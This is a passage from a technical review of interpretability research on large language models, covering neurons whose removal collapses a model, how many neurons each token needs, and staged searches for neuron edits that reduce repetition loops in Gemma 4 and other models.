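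The paper's own comparison covers MLP neurons proper. Qin and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units among the two factors that a gated neuron multiplies together, which amounts to ablating the neurons themselves:

| Model | Normal perplexity | Top 10 removed | Top 100 removed | Top 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.2 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 307.4 |
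| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 497.6 |

In the two smaller models, nearly all the damage from removing 100 neurons came from the first 10. Some MLP neurons evidently matter much more than others, but removing 10 or 100 neurons did far less harm than removing four coordinates of the blocks' output.

The random controls are weaker than they look. Removing up to 1,000 random units from the 70-billion-parameter models raised perplexity only gradually, but a thousand units drawn from a billion would rarely include an important one. Separate controls cover attention and the other MLP projections. For the gate projection, the paper reports the same figures for random and top-ranked units, so at least one set must be wrong. None of the controls removes random down-projection units from the same layers, as a matched control would. A matched control would very probably support the main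 result, since the collapses are so extreme, but it would show how much of the effect is specific to these coordinates.

Ranking units by activation size or by gradient also failed to find the critical ones. Removing the top 1,000 units in either ranking raised perplexity only modestly. The subset test suggests that the gradient misses critical units because the others can compensate when one changes slightly, so the output hardly changes.

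In November 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported "super weights", individual weights in the down-projection whose removal badly damages a model. Each weight dᵢⱼ links one neuron to one output coordinate. Removing a coordinate deletes all its links, so a critical unit may be important because one of those links is a super weight. Qin and colleagues note that their critical units and super weights lie in the same part of the network. They present the units as a different phenomenon because the model collapses only when several are removed at once, but they don't report whether any critical coordinate contains a known super weight.

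### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for units that are strongly active whatever the model is doing. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the size of every unit's activation over the response and kept the most active units in each part of each layer. They then took the units that appeared in all four lists and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model failed. They call the resulting set keystone neurons.

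A "neuron" here is one row or column of a projection in the attention or MLP block. The total of 1,245,184 neurons for Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with counting every MLP neuron twice, once for a weight vector that reads the residual stream and once for its output vector. The keystone sets ranged from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and were always less than 0.25 percent of a model's neurons. Sets found with different prompts had an average Jaccard overlap of 74 to 97 percent, depending on the model.

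Without its keystone neurons, every model scored zero on all four benchmarks. Removing the same number of random neurons usually did little harm, although Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell from 94 to 64 percent. In a stronger control, Ji and colleagues drew the random neurons from one kind of projection at a time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's general-knowledge score then stayed between 70 and 72 percent, close to its original score.

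The two searches covered some of the same models, and both measured perplexity on a collection of web text called C4:

| Model | Critical units | Perplexity without them | Keystone neurons | Perplexity without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 1,080,000 | 69 | 53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 1,410,000 | 42 | 779 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 76,100 | 1,077 | 18,824 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 3,700 | 2,090 | 7,068 |
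| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 255,000 | 126 | 20,981 |

The keystone sets are much larger, and removing them damages prediction less in four of the five models. The two kinds of unit also lie in different places. Keystone neurons in the Llama models are spread fairly evenly across the layers and include parts of the attention blocks, where Qin and colleagues found nothing critical. Ji and colleagues did not compare their lists with the earlier ones, but the sets are probably largely different.

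The oddest result is for Qwen3-8B, which scored zero on every benchmark after its 126 keystone neurons were removed but still predicted ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on C4 rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 when random neurons were removed. One of the benchmarks, MMLU, has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. A score of zero means that the model stopped giving answers that the scoring program could parse. It may have lost its knowledge or only its ability to write a usable reply, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. The same applies to Qin and colleagues' critical units. Removing them reduced the scores of three large models to exactly zero on seven benchmarks, and one of those models answered every question with a row of backslashes.

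### Whether these units carry abilities or keep activations stable

Qin and colleagues conclude that critical units control core language processing, and Ji and colleagues similarly call keystone neurons a backbone for the model's capabilities. But a unit can be necessary for every ability without performing the main computations itself, just as a computer's power supply is necessary for every program but does no arithmetic. The unit could carry information that every ability uses, or keep other activations in the range that later layers can handle.

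For the critical units, the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Qin and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor instead of removing them. The table gives perplexity on ordinary text:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unaltered) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
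| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Qin and colleagues used these figures to confirm that complete removal does the most damage. Reversing the sign of the activations (a factor of −1) did far less harm than removing them (a factor of 0), and halving them did almost none. If later layers used information carried by these units, reversing the sign should have done at least as much harm as removal. It matters most that the activations are large, whether positive or negative.

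The transformer's normalization step could produce this pattern. Before using the residual vector, each block divides every coordinate by the root mean square of them all. Suppose a vector has 99 coordinates equal to 1 and one equal to 1,000. The root mean square is about 100, so the 99 ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.01. Changing the large one to −1,000 leaves them at 0.01, and halving it only raises them to 0.02. Setting it to zero raises them to about 1, a hundred times their usual size, so every later computation receives inputs far outside its normal range. This would explain why the sign matters so little, but not why a factor of 0.3 is already so destructive.

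Qin and colleagues reject the idea that the units are "scale outliers", meaning that they matter only because of their unusual size, but their evidence doesn't settle the question. They found the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not an important role for large values. They report that the values of the rescaling step did not change after the removal. That cannot be true of the activations in a model whose output has collapsed, so the figure probably refers to the step's fixed weights. They also deleted the rescaling step from one layer at a time, and the model still collapsed, but all the other layers still had theirs. They suggest, but do not test, a link with attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive much of the attention whatever their content.

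The evidence on keystone neurons, by contrast, suggests that they do more than supply a large constant. If that were all they did, replacing each activation with a typical value should preserve the model's performance. Ji and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using either a neuron's average over a response or its value at the first generated token, and the model still scored zero on all four benchmarks. In two Qwen models, scaling keystone neurons up or down by fairly modest amounts also lowered benchmark scores steeply, while random neurons tolerated a much wider range of scaling.

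So keystone neurons seem to carry something that changes from token to token, even though their activations vary less than those of most neurons. This doesn't show that the model's abilities reside in them. Ji and colleagues replaced 90 activations at once, some of them inside attention blocks, and a few that need exact values could account for the failure of the whole set. The critical units found by Qin and colleagues look more like stabilisers. A direct test would remove these units and then restore the rest of the residual vector to its usual scale. If the model recovered, it would have needed the units only to maintain that scale.

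### Training only the keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. They used 10,000 mathematics problems and, in separate runs, 10,000 examples of judging whether a prompt is safe. One version updated all the weights, and the other updated only those of the keystone neurons. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

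| Model and benchmark | Before training | All weights | Keystone neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 49.6 | 31.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, school mathematics | 83.4 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general knowledge | 70.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safety judgements | 71.5 | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 23.6 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
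| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, school mathematics | 29.3 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, safety judgements | 52.0 | 69.2 | 73.4 |

In every row, training a few dozen keystone neurons worked better than training all the weights. For mathematics in the larger model, however, full training was easy to beat. It made the model worse at mathematics, so the settings clearly did not suit it, and keystone training gained at most 3.3 points on the paper's four mathematics benchmarks. Both methods used the same learning rate, although the best rate often depends on how many weights are trained. The results for the smaller model and for safety judgements are more convincing, because full training helped there and keystone training helped more.

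These results don't show that training keystone neurons works better than training an equal number of random neurons, because Ji and colleagues compared keystone training only with full training and the untrained model. Any tight limit on which weights can change might protect a model from overfitting to 10,000 examples. It is also unclear how much the keystone neurons changed. The paper reports an average weight change of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the larger model, compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ under full training, and describes this as a very small recalibration. But if the average covers whole matrices in which nearly every row is frozen, the few trained rows could have changed about as much as they did under full training.

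### How many neurons a model needs for each token

Removing the strongest units tests whether they are necessary. To test whether the strongest MLP neurons are sufficient, researchers keep them and remove the rest. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like Mixtral, this is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its experts. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons. When the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

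This is a much stricter standard than the tenfold rise in perplexity that Qin and colleagues used. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9 percent increase in loss raises its perplexity by about 6 percent, while a tenfold rise in perplexity would more than double the loss.

The 320 neurons are chosen separately for each token, so a neuron dropped at one token may be among the strongest at the next, and most neurons might be needed somewhere in a long text. The model must also compute all the activations before the strongest can be chosen. The experiment therefore shows that few neurons have much effect at any one token, not that most of the network can be removed. By contrast, the image network Inception-v3 broke when Ghorbani and Zou removed the same random tenth of its filters for every image.

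Weak activations do little because each adds only a small multiple of the neuron's output vector. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in roughly the top or bottom 3 percent of their range. Ranking activations by strength is still crude, since a strong activation may not affect the next token at all. Ranking by effect might mean keeping fewer than 320.

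The 7.8 percent figure excludes the shared expert, a feed-forward block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. As inneratom-ai pointed out in reply, counting that block's neurons as kept raises the share to about 18 percent of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 percent of them gives the same rise in loss.

The reply also tested whether the result holds for other models. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense, meaning that every token passes through the same feed-forward blocks. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons per token it takes to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent:

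| Dense family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Anyone who wants to account for a whole prediction therefore has more neurons to examine in a larger model, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

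Part of the increase may come from setting the allowance as a percentage of the loss. Larger models have lower loss, so 2.9 percent of it is a smaller absolute amount (0.087 if the loss is 3, but 0.058 if it is 2). The increase might be smaller with a fixed allowance, but a twentyfold increase would be unlikely to disappear.

The texts used also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire's results were based on and whether the results would hold for nonsense, for prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or for patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers most need their methods to work on strange inputs, which may well activate neurons that respond weakly to ordinary text.

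### Neurons with one main job

Goodfire's interest in sparsity was part of a larger argument about whether neurons are worth studying. Many researchers had given up on them because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One explanation, superposition, is that networks have more concepts than neurons and so pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the famous examples of such neurons had been misread and that most neurons develop by extending one job into related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

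Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. The figures come from preliminary audits, and the essay presents them as a working hypothesis. They also depend on what counts as one job and how far into the weak activations one looks.

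Shone and Dunlap asked a narrower question: how often does a neuron add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time? They found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with Cammarata's figure, because a neuron can do two jobs in different contexts without ever doing both at once. The neuron that contributes "John" to two unrelated facts does not count as a case of this either, since it adds the same word each time.

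They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This helps explain why a model can use so many neurons for one prediction, since neurons in many layers can each supply a small part of the same concept. It also means that a neuron can be easy to describe and still be one of thousands that the model needs, just as a fact can be readable but distributed across many units.

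### Why three units can break a model that needs thousands

A toy network shows that the two results don't conflict. Let three units s₁, s₂ and s₃ set a scale, and let a thousand units w₁ to w₁₀₀₀ each supply a small part of the answer:

output = max(s₁, s₂, s₃) × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀)

If every unit has the value 1, the output is 1,000. Removing any two of s₁, s₂ and s₃ leaves the output unchanged, but removing all three reduces it to zero, which matches the sudden collapse that Qin and colleagues observed. Removing three of the other units lowers the output by only 0.3 percent.

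Now suppose we want to keep the output within 2.9 percent of 1,000. We need only one of the three scale units, but at least 971 of the thousand others, because losing any 30 of them lowers the output by 3 percent. Preserving the output therefore takes at least 972 units, even though removing just the three scale units, which produce nothing on their own, is enough to destroy it.

The difference follows from the general rule in the first section that a sufficient set must contain at least one unit from every set whose removal breaks the behaviour. Finding one small set whose removal breaks the behaviour shows only that at least one of its units must be kept. There may be many other such sets, and here every group of 30 ordinary units is one. A small critical set is therefore no evidence that a model's abilities are located in a few units.

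The number of units that must be kept also depends on how much of the model's behaviour we want to preserve. Loss depends on everything that affects the next token, including grammar, topic, style and facts, while a single contrast depends on much less. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control one grammatical behaviour, but a model of ordinary size needs tens of thousands to predict a token almost as well as it does with all of them.

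## Repetition loops in Gemma 4: a search by layer, then by neuron

A language model sometimes writes the same phrase over and over until it reaches its length limit. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), this fault became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Loops are convenient for a search because researchers can test an edit by letting the model write and counting the loops with a short program. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested edits to Google's Gemma 4 models this way, narrowing their search from whole layers to single neurons.

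Researchers still disagree about what causes repetition loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts two explanations, repetition in the training text and properties of the trained network. Experiments have not yet distinguished between them. A search in a frozen network does not depend on the answer, because the weights produce the loops however training shaped them.

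### Earlier searches for repetition neurons

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, looked for neurons that make Llama-2-7B repeat itself when it translates. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had done for facts. A neuron that scores highly during a repetition might only help to write that phrase, so they also scored neurons on the phrase's first, legitimate appearance. They removed the top 300 neurons in this second ranking from the repetition ranking and kept the five highest-scoring neurons that remained.

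Setting these five to zero reduced repetition in Chinese-to-English translation by 8.6 percent. But the model repeated itself in only 0.35 percent of translations, so the reduction amounts to 3 translations in 10,000. Setting to zero only the neurons that the search found in all four translation directions increased the reduction to 25.7 percent, or 9 in 10,000.

*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) ranks neurons from all layers together by the difference in their mean activation. For each of four models, Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 repetitive texts and compared every neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30. The top neurons were mostly in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Setting them to zero from the start of the repetition prevented it in up to 25 percent of new texts, or 35 percent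 with the best settings, and worked better than setting random neurons to zero. This does not show that the selected neurons cause roughly 30 percent of the problem, as Hiraoka and Inui infer, because other neurons may keep a loop going when the selected ones are off.

Removing repetition neurons can also harm in-context learning, and the harm depends on which layers the neurons are in. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, removed 250 repetition neurons at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether it could still learn a pattern such as "XHXH" from ten examples. Removing neurons from the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40 percent, but the model then recognised 38 to 68 percentage points fewer of the patterned sequences. Part of this drop came from the model answering "no pattern"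 more often, since it got better at patternless sequences. Removing neurons from the middle fifth also reduced repetition, and recognition of patterned sequences fell by at most 7 points.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier staged search. The researchers ranked layers by how strongly each promoted repeating a word, for example "Jack" over "Jackson" after a string of Jacks. Within the top two layers, they amplified the features of a sparse autoencoder one by one and kept those that made the model repeat itself. In layer 9 of GPT-2, amplifying all the selected features raised the repetition score on list questions from 0.37 to 0.72, while amplifying other features left it at 0.37. This confirms little, because the researchers had chosen the features for that effect. Switching the selected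 features off is a better test, and doing so lowered the score to 0.19, but the paper gives no figures for switching off random features.

Repetition may not always depend on a few units. In models that write protein sequences, *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a pattern spread over many dimensions instead of a few specialised neurons.

### The failure and the loop detector

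Lazaridis and colleagues studied four models. Three are dense: E2B and E4B, which have 5 and 8 billion parameters according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and a 31-billion-parameter model (31B). The fourth, 26B, is a mixture-of-experts model. All four tend to loop when a user asks for a long factual list. When asked for the 88 constellations, E2B got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining place.

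The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. This can also stop the model from repeating words it needs. With a penalty of 1.3, E4B produced corrupted code in at least 20 of 30 attempts at one programming task, although a penalty of 1.15 did no harm.

Lazaridis and colleagues found and chose their edits using eight list prompts, including ones about the episodes of the television series *Firefly* and *The Wire*. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds, with the model's "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) on and off. This gave 128 selection runs per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long. Each unedited model looped in 10 to 14 of these runs.

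Their detector looks for two kinds of loop:

- In a tight loop, the text ends with an exact sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row.
- In a soft loop, at least four consecutive lines are identical once the program strips numbering, capitals and extra spaces.

Human reviewers checked 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. They judged 44 to be repetitive. The detector had flagged 36 of those and 5 others, so its precision was 36/41, or 0.878, and its recall was 36/44, or 0.818. The misses were mostly long blocks of text that exceeded the 40-token limit or changed slightly each time. The sample deliberately mixed flagged and unflagged outputs, so these figures do not give the error rate in ordinary use.

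When the 31B model lists constellations, it sometimes ends its reasoning with an alphabetical check, noting "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. The detector treats these as four identical lines, so it can mistake a complete list for a loop. In longer runs of the unedited model, Lazaridis and colleagues found eight complete lists flagged for this reason. Five of the 14 loops flagged in the 31B selection runs were soft loops on the same prompt, so some of these may also have been false alarms.

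### From whole layers to edited neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues began with one captured loop per model. They set the output of each attention block and each MLP block to zero, one at a time, and measured how the probability of the next loop token changed. For E4B, which has 42 layers, this takes 84 runs on the captured text. The sweep pointed to layer 18 in E4B, layer 36 in 31B and layers 13 to 15 in E2B. In 26B, the signal was spread over layers 21 to 26.

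In the dense models, they then scored the MLP neurons of a candidate layer by gradient times activation:

score of neuron i = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × ∂log P(t)/∂aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the neuron's activation at token position j, and P(t) is the probability of the loop token t. The score estimates how much log P(t) would change if the neuron were silenced. A neuron with a negative score supports the loop, and one with a positive score works against it. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1 at a single position scores −0.2, so silencing it should multiply the loop token's probability by about 0.82.

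In the 26B model, removing neurons from the shared expert badly damaged mathematics, so the edits targeted routed experts instead. Each routed expert's score was how much more often the model chose it inside the captured loop than before the loop. The model chose three experts for under 6 percent of tokens before the loop and over 60 percent inside it. Unlike the gradient score, this score measures only association with the loop.

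The researchers permanently changed the weights of the highest-ranked units. For a neuron, they multiplied its output vector by zero to remove its effect, by a number above 1 to amplify it, or by a negative number to reverse it. They repeated the selection runs with each candidate edit and looked for the smallest edit that reduced loops without lowering benchmark scores much.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops in 128 selection runs | Largest benchmark loss |
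|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron in layer 10 multiplied by −0.8, one in layer 12 by 3 | 13 → 0 | 0.74 points |
| E4B | 3 of 430,080 neurons set to zero, all in layer 18 | 14 → 2 | 0.86 points |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons in layer 36 set to zero | 14 → 1 | 0.37 points |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 routed experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 0.86 points |

The 31B edit covers only 0.082 percent of the neurons in the whole model, but it is much less sparse than that suggests, because all 1,062 neurons are in one layer and make up about 5 percent of it. They combine the 1,000 top neurons from a *Firefly* loop with the 100 top neurons from a loop on *The Wire*. Keeping only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs. Lazaridis and colleagues took this as a sign that different prompts involve different neurons. But the shared sets contained only 10 to 33 neurons, so they may have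 failed because they were small.

### Why the best E2B edit was in earlier layers

In E2B's captured loop, the model gave the next token, "Scor" (the start of "Scorpius"), a probability of 0.99997. Removing layer 13's MLP block lowered this to 0.017, removing layer 15's lowered it to 0.002, and removing layer 14's attention block brought it almost to zero. Yet silencing neurons in these layers did not prevent loops. In layer 15 it was worse than no edit, because the model settled on a different constellation. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20 and counted loops in full generations. Layer 10 was the only one where editing a few neurons reliably stopped the loops without lowering benchmark scores.

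The ablation and the generations measured different things. The ablation started from a text that was already looping, so it showed which blocks write the next repeated word. To prevent a loop, an edit has to act earlier, while the model can still continue the list correctly. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch between where tracing locates a fact and where editing that fact works.

Silencing the selected layer-10 neuron at the loop position changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that the neuron has a tiny effect at each token, which builds up over hundreds of them. This is plausible, but their measurement can't establish it, because a probability so close to 1 barely changes even when the odds change a lot. An edit that cut the odds of "Scor" to a quarter would lower its probability only from 0.99997 to 0.99988. Earlier in the list,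 where the wrong constellation might have a probability of 0.5, the same change in odds would lower it to 0.2. The neuron could therefore have a substantial effect when the loop begins.

Reversing the neuron also has a stronger effect than removing it. Setting the three strongest loop-supporting neurons in layer 10 to zero left 4 loops in 128 runs, so those neurons are not necessary for every loop. Multiplying only the top neuron's output by −1 left no loops. The reversed output pushes equally hard in the opposite direction, which may overcome other neurons that would have kept the loop going. This shows that the neuron can control the behaviour, but does not test whether it is necessary. The one-neuron edit also lowered an instruction-following score by 2.6 points, so the researchers preferred the two-neuron version.

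### Held-out prompts and random edits

Choosing the best of many edits on a fixed set of runs will exaggerate how well that edit works. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore kept the four edits unchanged and tested them with new seeds on six other prompts. Four were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops, and two were new, on the American states and the chemical elements. In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 runs.

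They also made five random edits per model as matched controls. The table converts the reported rates into loops per 48 runs:

| Model and thinking mode | Unedited | Selected edit | Random edits, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B, off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
| E4B, on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
| E4B, off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 31B, on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B, off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |
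| 26B, on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B, off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |
| Total | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

The selected edit beat all five random ones for E4B in both modes, for E2B without thinking and for 31B with thinking. With only five random edits, a selection with no advantage would beat them all about one time in six, but the margins for E4B are wide. For 26B, the selected experts did no better than random ones. In the totals, random edits alone removed about 13 of the 46 loops. Some of that drop may be chance, but without the random edits for comparison, the whole drop of 34 would have seemed to come from editing the selected units.

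The test provides little evidence about other tasks. With or without the edits, every loop occurred on the four reworded prompts and none on the two new ones. The overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 18.0 when the researchers resampled the prompts to account for their small number. For each model separately, the interval included zero.

The single-neuron edit did worst on new runs. On held-out runs of E2B, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4, removing five and introducing three, a change well within chance. The model also finished its answer in 81 of 96 runs instead of 90. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, with an abstract that began with "Yes." The paper was later retitled as a question about when one neuron can fix loops, and its text presents the one-neuron result as a success on the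 selection runs only.

Although the two-neuron edit reduced loops, it lowered E2B's coverage of the items on closed lists from 79.5 to 69.5 percent. Coverage barely changed in the other three models.

The benchmark results are reassuring but imprecise. Scores on the five benchmarks used during selection changed by −0.86 to +2.03 points. Scores on three others, with 500 questions each, changed by −3.4 to +4.0 points, and none of these changes was statistically detectable. But the test could easily miss a loss of a few points: for E2B on yes-or-no reading questions, the interval ran from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 1.6.

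### Different loops give different rankings

Each layer choice rested on very few captured loops, so Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the ranking on six loops each for E4B and 31B. The strongest layer in the ablation sweep never matched the one they had edited. Within the selected layer, the neuron rankings also differed greatly:

| | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, loops from the same prompt | 0.056 | 0.122 |
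| Overlap of the top 100 neurons, same prompt | 0.097 | 0.205 |
| Rank correlation, different prompts | 0.007 | 0.138 |
| Overlap of the top 100 neurons, different prompts | 0.081 | 0.198 |

Most of the 10,240 neurons in an E4B layer probably have almost no effect on a given loop, so their order is mostly noise, and the correlation over the whole layer can be near zero even if the top neurons are repeatable. The overlap of the top 100 is more informative. An overlap of 0.097 means that two lists share between 10 and 18 neurons, depending on the definition of overlap, whereas two random lists would share about one, so the rankings contain some repeatable signal. But the overlap was almost as large between different prompts as within one, so some of the recurring neurons may be active in most text.

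The scoring method may add to the instability. Where the loop token already has a probability of 0.99997, raising its logit hardly changes log P(t), so the gradient is close to zero. Mozer and Smolensky had the same problem in 1989 with cases their network already got right. The scores may then depend mainly on positions where the model is less certain, which will vary from loop to loop.

The E4B edit worked on new seeds and beat every random edit, so the unstable rankings don't invalidate it. They do mean that another captured loop might well have led to a different layer and different neurons. Editing those neurons might also have worked, if many small sets can disrupt the loop, or it might have failed. The researchers did not build and test an edit from each capture to find out.

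### Longer runs and other models

At 1,536 tokens, a run can end before it is clear whether the model would ever finish. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore allowed 4,000 or 8,000 tokens on the three prompts most likely to cause trouble, with thinking on. E2B and E4B finished naturally in at least 46 of 48 runs in every setting. The larger models did not:

| Model, 48 runs | Ended in a loop | Corrected itself until the limit | Finished |
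|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |

The edits removed many loops, but most of those runs turned into what the paper calls doom looping, in which the model repeatedly expresses doubt about the same fact and rewrites it. Fewer runs finished than before. The 31B edit also seems to have disrupted the alphabetical check that had triggered false alarms. At 4,000 tokens, the unedited model completed the constellation list with this check in 5 of 8 runs, and the edited model in only 1. A mild repetition penalty helped, and with it the edited models finished slightly more often than the unedited ones. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect the models lack the facts needed for the lists, in which case removing a few neurons could not supply them.

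Edits found by the same kind of search also reduced loops in two other model families. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons in layer 12 cut loops on 400 new prompts from 74 to 42 by the researchers' detector, and from 181 to 104 by another detector that also finds longer repeated passages. For comparison, they trained the model on examples of better choices at the points where loops begin. After this training, neither detector found any loops, although 113 of the 181 answers that had looped still ran to the length limit. The same training brought no net improvement in E4B. In LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a 100-neuron edit reduced loops from 4 to 1 in nine runs, but one of five random edits did equally well.

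### What the layer stage contributed

Ablating whole layers first could greatly reduce computation in the last stage, where testing one edit on all the selection runs takes up to 128 × 1,536, or about 197,000, generated tokens. For E4B, Lazaridis and colleagues list edits of 1, 3 and 10 neurons in the selected layer. Trying the same three sizes in all 42 layers would have required testing 126 edits instead of 3. The layer search did not reduce the computation needed to score neurons, because the scores came from gradients.

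There is little evidence that layer 18 was a good choice. The random edits were made in the same layer as the selected ones, so they test the choice of neurons within layer 18, not the choice of layer. In E2B, where the researchers did compare layers by full generations, their final choice was outside the range that ablation had indicated. Ranking neurons across the whole network and testing a few small sets from the top of that list would need no more generations than the staged search, but the study does not include this. For E4B and 31B, the case for the selected neurons therefore rests on the full generations and the random edits, and would be just as strong if the researchers had guessed the layer.

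## One or two layers against all parameters: what the narrower search saves

Two other cases allow a closer comparison of narrow and whole-network searches than the Gemma 4 edits do. In one, several groups repaired the same fault in the same small model, some by editing two layers and others by searching the whole network. In the other, researchers trained either one layer or all layers of a model without gradients.

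Limiting a search to a few layers takes work to choose the layers and more work to search inside them. It can also give a worse result if a better change lay in another layer. These effects should be reported separately, because a narrow search may seem to take little work only because someone else has already chosen the layers.

### An agent repairs reasoning loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model with 24 layers and 873 million parameters. In thinking mode it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it did this in 93 percent of its answers, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9 percent.

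In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working as an agent, to improve the small model's mathematics by editing its weights. The agent could analyse the weights in Python and send 50 requests to run the model. Each request could cover hundreds of texts, so the agent could run the model on far more than 50 texts.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the search from the agent's logs. The agent wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a "loop direction" u. It then changed the output vectors of MLP neurons in layers 15 and 19:

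new dⱼ = dⱼ − α (u · dⱼ) u

Here dⱼ is neuron j's output vector. With α = 1, the neuron writes nothing along u. With α = 6, it writes in the opposite direction along u, five times as strongly as before.

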